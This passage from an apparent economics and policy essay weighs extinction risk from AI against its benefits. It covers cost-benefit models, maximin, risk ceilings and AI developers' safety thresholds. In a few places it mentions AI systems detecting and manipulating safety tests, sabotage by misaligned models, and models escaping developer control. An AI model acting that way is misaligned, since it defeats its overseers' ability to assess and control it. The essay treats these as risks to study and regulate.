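Shulman and Thornley object to government policies based on such totals. If future generations never existing would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by living people is worthwhile for a tiny reduction in risk. A government might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. It might fund these measures by raising taxes and cutting pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could adopt such a programme and keep its voters' support. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which citizens rarely have to pay much more than is in their own interest.

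They also think little safety would be lost, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures achieve less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would remove half a percentage point, and an early-warning system that halves the second would remove the same amount. But once one measure is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point.

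The calculation can still count what living people would pay to protect the future, which Shulman and Thornley call altruistic willingness to pay. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for refuges that help survivors rebuild civilisation, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. There is a precedent in disability law, where the US Department of Justice has counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

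Leigh starts from what extinction destroys. He writes society's welfare as the expected value of:

*W* = ∫ *e*<sup>−ρ*t*</sup> *u*(*c*<sub>*t*</sub>) *S*<sub>*t*</sub> d*t*

Here *c* is consumption, ρ is the discount rate, and *S* is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In a depression or a war, *c* falls and later recovers. At extinction, *S* falls to 0 and stays there, so all later welfare disappears. The formula makes this permanence explicit, but the size of the loss depends on ρ. The formula also leaves out population size. If *c* means consumption per person, a war that killed 99 percent of people and left the survivors as rich as before would not reduce welfare in this formula.

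Leigh agrees with Shulman and Thornley that ordinary valuation already supports large spending on safety, even if unborn people count for nothing, but they disagree about whether spending no more than that would be a failure. Unborn people cannot vote, buy insurance or sue, so living people decide how much unborn people's interests count. Shulman and Thornley accept this as a limit on what a democracy should do, while Leigh sees it as the ultimate market failure.

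The democratic argument is a good reason for a government not to impose huge sacrifices on unwilling voters, but it does not show that extinction is no worse than the deaths it causes. It also depends on opinions that can change, and Shulman and Thornley hope to persuade people to pay more for the future. Their claim that cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much safety is less secure, because it assumes that cheap measures work. If only a very expensive measure could prevent a disaster, the two policies would have very different results.

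### One country or the whole world

A government that counts only its own citizens ignores most of the people a global catastrophe would kill. When Posner estimated the value of American defences against bioterrorism, he left out foreign casualties because the programme was meant to protect Americans. Under President Biden, however, the US government included harm to foreigners when it put a price on carbon emissions.

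If foreigners count, an analyst also has to choose a price for their lives. Posner notes that willingness to pay for safety rises with income, so a VSL from American workers does not describe most victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The choice has a large effect on Shulman and Thornley's cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. Using their VSL of $7 million and their discounting, and assuming for illustration that foreigners would pay a tenth as much as Americans, the cut has these values:

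| Whose lives count | Expected lives saved | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only | 181,500 | $646 billion |
| Everyone, foreigners at $700,000 each | 5 million | $2.4 trillion |
| Everyone, at $7 million each | 5 million | $17.8 trillion |

A $2 trillion programme that achieved this cut would fail a cost-benefit test if the United States counted only Americans, but pass if it counted everyone. A $10 trillion programme that achieved the same cut would pass only if every life were valued at the American figure.

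Giving poorer people's lives a lower price makes sense if they have to pay for the protection themselves, even though it looks unjust. A family that would rather spend its next $100 on food than on safety gains nothing when the government makes it pay for safety instead. That reason doesn't apply if Americans pay the whole bill. The right amount to spend then depends on how much Americans are willing to give up to protect other people, which neither country's VSL measures.

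Small countries have even less reason to act alone. For a country of 27 million people, roughly Australia's population, the same cut in risk is worth about $53 billion at $7 million a life, less than the cost of a $400 billion package that the United States could justify by itself. Free-riding further weakens the incentive to act, and Posner notes that large countries may hold back to avoid rewarding the countries that wait.

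Governments could overcome this without becoming more generous to foreigners. If every country contributed up to what the cut was worth to its own citizens, the contributions in this example could reach $2.4 trillion, the same total as in the table's second row. Under a treaty, countries could therefore jointly fund a $2 trillion programme that none of them would fund alone.

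## Weighing extinction risk against the benefits of AI

Safety research costs money, but slowing or stopping AI deprives people of what AI would have given them, including higher incomes and perhaps longer lives. Anyone evaluating a pause therefore has to weigh the chance that AI kills everyone against the benefits if it does not. Published estimates of the highest risk worth accepting range from less than 1 in 100,000 to almost 100 percent.

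### Ten percent growth and a yearly risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI raises consumption growth to 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, and that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the 1 percent figure "completely made up". He values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, based on a VSL of about $10 million.

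One more year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent in every later year, a gain of 0.1 of a year's consumption per year. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all those years, each worth six years' consumption, so the expected loss is 0.06 of a year's consumption per year. The gain is larger, so society should continue. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss, 1 percent of 10, then equals the gain of 0.1.

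How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion (η). If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(*c*) when η is 1, and 7*c* − 1 when η is 2. The first expression reaches 10 very slowly and the second almost at once:

| η | Years of using AI | Final consumption, today = 1 | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
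| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.12 from the start, and society should not use AI at any of these values of η. When η is 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the recommendation from using AI for forty years to never using it, even though the risk figure is invented.

### Why unlimited wealth adds so little

In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk once, when they first use AI. If they survive, consumption either grows at 10 percent a year forever or becomes infinite immediately, depending on the scenario. Without AI, it grows at 2 percent a year. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year and assumes that 1 percent of people die each year.

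With η at 2, his assumptions put the utility of a year of life at 6 today, with death at zero, and it can never exceed 7. Ordinary growth would already raise the discounted average to 6.5. Growth of 10 percent raises it to 6.83, and infinite consumption to 7. The highest acceptable risks are therefore:

1 − 6.5/6.83 = 4.9%

1 − 6.5/7 = 7.1%

This ceiling limits the risk that money can justify, as it does with compensation for a large personal risk, so even infinite wealth is not worth a 10 percent chance of extinction. With η at 1 there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust setting η to 1 here.

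### Longer lives as the reward

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also cures diseases. Jones supposes that it halves ordinary mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
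| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The limit on how much extra consumption can improve welfare does not apply to extra years of life. At a 1 percent discount rate, halving mortality raises the discounted number of years a person can expect from 50 to 66.7. If obtaining that gain carries a 25 percent chance of death, the expected number is still 50, so the medical benefit alone justifies a risk of up to about 25 percent. Faster growth raises the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points.

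Giving more weight to the future strengthens the effect of lower mortality on the acceptable risk. With η at 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if mortality halves. Part of the rise comes from a larger population, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. Jones also gives an example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a 50 percent risk.

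These results, like Jones's later spending model, give extinction no weight beyond the deaths it causes. Jones acknowledges that giving extinction more weight could lower the acceptable risk.

### A planner who refuses

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious answer. They assume that growth can accelerate greatly only if AI takes over the main economic decisions, because humans would otherwise slow it down. With growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover and a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent when η is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 when η is 2. If the yearly risk instead keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never builds the technology at either value of η unless the risk barely rises with wealth.

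Most of the gap between the two papers comes from how bad they assume death is. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of death equal to that of a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption when η is 1.5 and 47,000 when η is 2, compared with six in Jones's model. On Jones's scale, 430 corresponds to a VSL of roughly $700 million, far more than any wage study supports. Setting a year of life equal to six years' consumption in their formulas raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent when η is 1.5, and from almost nothing to about 8 percent when η is 2.

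Growiec and Prettner mention that AI might lower mortality but doubt that this matters much, because the extinction risk from AI appears far larger than the other extinction risks it could remove. This does not address Jones's argument, because his 25 percent comes from AI preventing deaths from heart disease and cancer, which are far more common than deaths from asteroids.

### When harm cannot be undone

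Society can also introduce AI gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that spreads across sectors of the economy and may turn out to be harmful, in which case some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so the best policy is to start with the sectors where the technology could do the least harm and extend it slowly.

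Suppose a new technology makes a sector 20 percent more productive and improves by 4 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, and if so, a disaster arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. When the disaster arrives, there is an even chance that the sector will be unable to abandon the technology and will suffer damage worth one and a half times its output. At a discount rate of 5 percent, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that the sector should wait nearly five years before adopting the technology. If the technology improved by only 3 percent a year, the wait would be just over three years. Faster progress justifies a longer delay because a more capable technology does more damage.

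Their planner is risk-neutral and counts damage as lost output, so the case for delay does not require a high η or a high price on life. It relies on people learning about the danger over time, and the model assumes they learn equally fast whether or not they use the technology. That assumption is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, but people would learn little about how superintelligent AI behaves from a decade without it.

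### Growth that pays for safety

Jones assumes that humanity faces no extinction risk if it rejects AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world where existing technology is already dangerous. If humanity needs 100 years to pass through a stage with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. Doubling the speed of progress lowers the total to about 4.9 percent, while stopping partway makes extinction eventually certain.

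Growth also makes safety more affordable. In their main example, the yearly risk is proportional to:

*A*<sup>α</sup> × *x*<sup>β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential consumption that people allow themselves. Technology raises the risk, but restraint lowers it faster, because β is larger than α. For instance, if α is 1 and β is 2, and people halve *x* when technology doubles, they consume as much as before at half the risk. If η is high enough, people choose this kind of restraint once they are rich, so the yearly risk rises at first and later falls. A high η thus makes wealthy societies more careful, just as it makes wealth a poor reward for risking extinction.

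In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a strong argument against halting all technology, but a weaker one against pausing AI. If most of the danger comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligent system, taking that step sooner does not make it safer, and never taking it avoids the danger. If only AI is sped up, it could also advance faster than safety research.

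### The best date for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. Bostrom, a philosopher who has warned about extinction risks for over twenty years, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would hold mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

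(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. It would fall to 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years, or to about 44 percent if people discounted future years at 3 percent, a rate Bostrom uses in later versions.

He then lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Without discounting, his assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

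(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)

Yearly mortality is *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> after it (1/1,400), and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these dates:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years |
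| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years |

When progress is slow, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents, unless people discount the distant years that a successful launch would add. Nobody has measured *k*, so the formula cannot give a real date.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to armies or less careful countries, or let computing power build up and cause a more sudden jump later.

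### What the disagreement is about

Several of these disputes are about facts, including how large the risk is, how fast safety research can move, how dangerous it is to wait, and whether longer lives require the dangerous kind of AI. On the last question, Bostrom calculates that if medicine or weaker AI could slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would expose people to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. Jones's 29 percent would shrink too, because people would get most of the mortality benefit without taking the extinction risk.

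Other disputes are about utility. Jones disagrees with Growiec and Prettner mostly because of the choice of η and the badness of death. For Bostrom, the main question is how much a very long life is worth. He notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, but he corrects for this only mildly. Someone with the preferences he assumes would still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double a remaining life of known length. Surveys could show whether people would take that gamble, but no one has the experience to judge what a thousandth year of life is worth.

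Measuring risk and utility does not settle who may accept the risk on everyone else's behalf. With η at 2 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, the best choice under Jones's formula for an average American is to stop AI immediately, but for someone with half that consumption it is to run AI for more than five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction. Old and sick people also gain more from an early launch than young people do. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst-off would favour a faster schedule, but that schedule would expose young and healthy people to a risk they might reasonably refuse.

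The people who decide whether to take the risk may not be typical. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice, and think these people's careers suggest unusually little fear of existential risk. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt a dangerous technology too quickly when they bear only part of the harm. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk.

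Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is in an age group that would gain from hurrying, according to Bostrom's model. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told another critic that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one. Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since nobody could opt out of a failed launch of superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse an operation.

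## Rules proposed or used in place of a price

Regulators and AI developers can decide about catastrophic risks without multiplying a probability by a price. They can avoid the worst possible outcome, set a maximum probability of disaster, wait until they know more, or use cost-benefit analysis only to choose among options that are already safe enough. These rules can lead to very different choices in the same situation.

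Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up with development. Suppose a government has to decide whether a company may release such a model, using the following invented figures. There is a 1 in 100 chance that the model has a dangerous flaw that nobody has noticed. If it does, and everyone can use it, there is a 1 in 100 chance that it leads to extinction. Immediate release would be worth $500 billion to Americans. A year of testing would cost $50 billion in delayed benefits and would have a 3 in 4 chance of finding the flaw if there is one. Restricting the model to vetted users would remove most of the benefit and most of the danger.

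At a VSL of $10 million, the lives of all Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, which gives these results:

| Option | Benefit | Extinction risk | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | $500 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $160 billion |
| Test for a year, release if no flaw appears | $447 billion | 1 in 40,000 | $85 billion | $362 billion |
| Release to vetted users only | $100 billion | 1 in 200,000 | $17 billion | $83 billion |
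| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the year of testing, or immediate release if the analyst forgets to include testing as an option. The four rules give these answers:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Least bad worst case | Never release |
| Ceiling of 1 in 100,000 on the risk | Vetted users or no release, with no preference between them |
| Keeping options open | Test for a year |
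| Cost-benefit analysis within the ceiling | Vetted users |

The two middle options matter because the risk is not fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that the danger depends on how developers build and test their systems. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster.

### The least bad worst case

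Under the maximin rule, a regulator chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. All three ways of releasing the model could end in extinction, while the worst result of never releasing it seems to be the loss of $500 billion. The rule therefore forbids release, and would do so even if the risk of extinction were one in a trillion.

Maximin needs a ranking of possible outcomes but no probabilities, so it appeals to people who think nobody can know them. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), thinks AI may be such a case. He asks how anyone could decide whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10 percent or 60 percent.

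Sunstein builds on three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using the maximin rule: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and the other choices could have results that people could hardly accept. Critics object that the rule is trivial under these conditions, since anyone would give up a gain they hardly want in order to avoid a catastrophe. Sunstein agrees that real decisions are seldom so easy, and that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

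In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but attractive under certain conditions. In 2024 he argued that it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding that worst case does not mean very large losses. If the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics. He accepts that society may then take too many precautions.

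In the example, refusing release costs each American about $1,500. Many people might accept that loss to avoid any chance of extinction, but they would be much less willing to give up a model that could cure most cancers. Maximin is therefore easiest to defend for models with small benefits, but these are probably also the least dangerous.

Regulators also often know something about the probabilities, and Sunstein concedes that complete ignorance of them is rare in regulation. If experts agreed that the risk of immediate release was between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, maximin would still forbid release, even though the benefits of release would exceed its expected cost throughout that range (the break-even risk is about 1 in 6,800).

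### When doing nothing could also end in disaster

Refusing to release the model could do more harm than the loss of income. A less careful company might release a similar model, or an engineered pandemic that the model could have helped to stop might kill everyone. Anthropic argues similarly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but a regulator still has to consider whether it is true.

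If both release and refusal could end in extinction, their worst cases are equally bad, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A stricter rule against anything that might cause extinction would forbid both.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a version of maximin based on Rawls's conditions, would consider only credible threats. That could break the tie if, for example, a careless rival were a realistic danger and extinction caused by this model were not. But deciding which threats are credible requires a judgement about probability, and people turn to maximin because they think they cannot make such judgements.

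The rule can also use up resources needed for other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other very bad hazards of known probability. If it pays whatever it takes to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left to prevent a very bad event that is 90 percent likely.

### A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe

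A regulator can instead reject any option whose chance of causing a catastrophe is above a fixed limit. This requires an estimate of the probability for each option but no price on a life. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the government may not approve immediate release or general release after a year of testing. It may allow release to vetted users or refuse release, but the limit does not rank these two options.

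*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes such limits already in use in other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a member of the public to face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year.

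Applying these limits to AI gives strange results. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the risk of extinction, so the nuclear limit would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, or 800,000 expected deaths a year. The British criterion line for industrial accidents, extended to 8 billion deaths, would allow a chance of only 1 in 800 billion a year. Both limits come from British safety regulators, but they differ by a factor of 80 million.

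A ceiling for each model also leaves the total risk uncontrolled. If companies release a hundred models and each carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI regulator could similarly set one limit for a whole industry, but would then have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

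Koessler and colleagues suggest a form that a limit for AI could take, but do not propose a particular number. One example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to choose the numbers.

They also doubt that anyone can yet estimate these risks well enough to base decisions directly on a ceiling. They recommend using the ceiling mainly to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. A company would first choose the highest risk it considers acceptable. It would then trace how an ability, such as giving instructions for making a biological weapon, could lead to deaths, and work out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed that limit. Capability tests are much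 more reliable than risk estimates, so the company would rely mostly on the tests day to day.

A company that must stay below a risk ceiling has a reason to produce low estimates. In the example, if the company says that its tests catch 95 percent of flaws instead of 75 percent, the risk after testing falls to 1 in 200,000 and general release becomes acceptable. Few outsiders could disprove the claim. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, which would make the total harder to manipulate.

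### Paying to keep options open

A government can still approve the model after waiting a year, but it cannot undo an extinction caused by approving it now. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information, option value. The rule is to delay approval whenever delay costs less than the expected gain from learning more. Testing for a year reduces the expected loss by $255 billion and costs about $53 billion in forgone benefits, so the rule clearly favors testing.

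Option value is therefore an easily overlooked part of cost-benefit analysis, not an alternative to it. Calculating it still requires a probability, a price and an estimate of how much people will learn. Until 2023, the White House told agencies in its guidance on regulatory analysis that they might defer a decision while they gathered data, but that delay has costs too. Sunstein points out that an agency that lacks data for a decision usually also lacks the data to calculate whether delay is worthwhile.

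In the example, the tests have to catch only about 15 percent of flaws to justify the year's delay. Even that may be difficult, since Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If the most dangerous models are also the best at passing tests, a year of good results could leave the danger almost unchanged. Waiting also achieves little if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, and any deaths during the year that the model could have helped prevent are irreversible too.

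In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh argues that uncertainty about extinction is a reason to give more weight to prevention, because nobody could learn from the failure and try again. This is a good reason to prefer a safeguard that works before a disaster over one that relies on correcting mistakes, but a government cannot use it to determine how long to wait.

### Cost-benefit analysis within a ceiling

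A government can combine the methods by rejecting every option above the ceiling and then choosing the remaining option with the highest net benefit. In the example, it releases the model to vetted users. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people, when asked how a society should distribute resources, wanted to maximise the average but let nobody fall below a decent minimum. He finds a similar rule plausible for precautions against disaster.

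The ceiling has an implied cost per life saved, even though nobody has to state one. Compared with testing the model and then releasing it to everyone, restricting it to vetted users gives up $347 billion and prevents 6,800 expected American deaths:

$347 billion ÷ 6,800 = $51 million per life

The $51 million is five times the VSL in the example. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the deaths it causes may be happy to pay it. But the figure follows from where the government set the ceiling, and a small change to the ceiling can remove that cost. With a ceiling of 1 in 30,000, the government would test the model and then release it to everyone.

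The combined rule also fails if every option is above the ceiling. Suppose a foreign company's model will create a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction whatever this government does. Even refusing release then leaves a risk a hundred times the ceiling. The government can only ask how much its own decision would raise or lower the risk.

### Capability thresholds in practice

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Ziosi and colleagues found that these policies mostly use capability thresholds instead of stating how likely and severe harm would be. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All the companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and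 they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds:

| Area | A model reaches the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
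| New types of chemical or biological weapon | can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon with effects at least as bad as those of Covid-19 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

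None of these thresholds includes a probability of catastrophe or a price on a life. Anthropic does promise a form of cost-benefit judgement in its regular risk reports, which must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, express likelihoods in words. For example, severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". That could mean 1 in 50 or 1 in a million, so if the limit on acceptable risk were between those figures, the wording would not show whether the risk was below it.

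Other companies use thresholds differently. According to Ziosi and colleagues, crossing a threshold in Meta's 2025 framework could lead the company to stop development or withhold a model, while in OpenAI's 2025 framework it triggered particular safety and security standards. Meta also assessed benefits alongside risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to add a safety margin to their thresholds, to allow for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. But it also lets them describe a risk in words such as "moderate", which makes a margin hard to add.

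### Risk compared with what

Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines in use, including human performance, the world before such models existed, the company's previous model and competitors' models. The same release can look safe or dangerous depending on the baseline.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. If it considers the industry's total risk high but goes ahead partly because its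 own contribution is relatively small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

Marginal risk is the right measure of one company's effect on the world, because a company cannot prevent dangers that its rivals will create anyway, but it is a poor measure of whether the world is safe. If a rule allows each new model to be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, the danger can be nearly seven times as high after twenty releases, even though each increase was small. A government can control the total, so a ceiling on total risk makes more sense for a government than for one company acting alone.

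### Catastrophe in state law

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

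New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

Britain's limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency. California's definition requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It also puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as human extinction. That is reasonable in a law that mainly requires companies to disclose their plans, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which models to ban. Anthropic's own policy uses a different definition, in which catastrophic risks are the most severe ones, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company deals with SB 53 in separate documents.

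### When the severity looks infinite

Safety engineers usually measure a risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They propose to handle this problem with the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, which requires a risk to be reduced unless the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

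ALARP cannot do this if the severity is infinite. Any reduction in the probability of extinction would then be worth an infinite amount, so no cost could be disproportionate to it. As under maximin, the company could never release a model with any risk.

ALARP gives an answer if each life has a finite value. Restricting the model in the example to vetted users costs $51 million per life saved, or about five times the VSL. The company must restrict the model under the tenfold ratio that British regulators once suggested for high risks to the public, but may release it to everyone after testing under their twofold ratio for low risks. Feakins and colleagues do not say which ratio should apply to extinction, or what value a company should place on preventing it.
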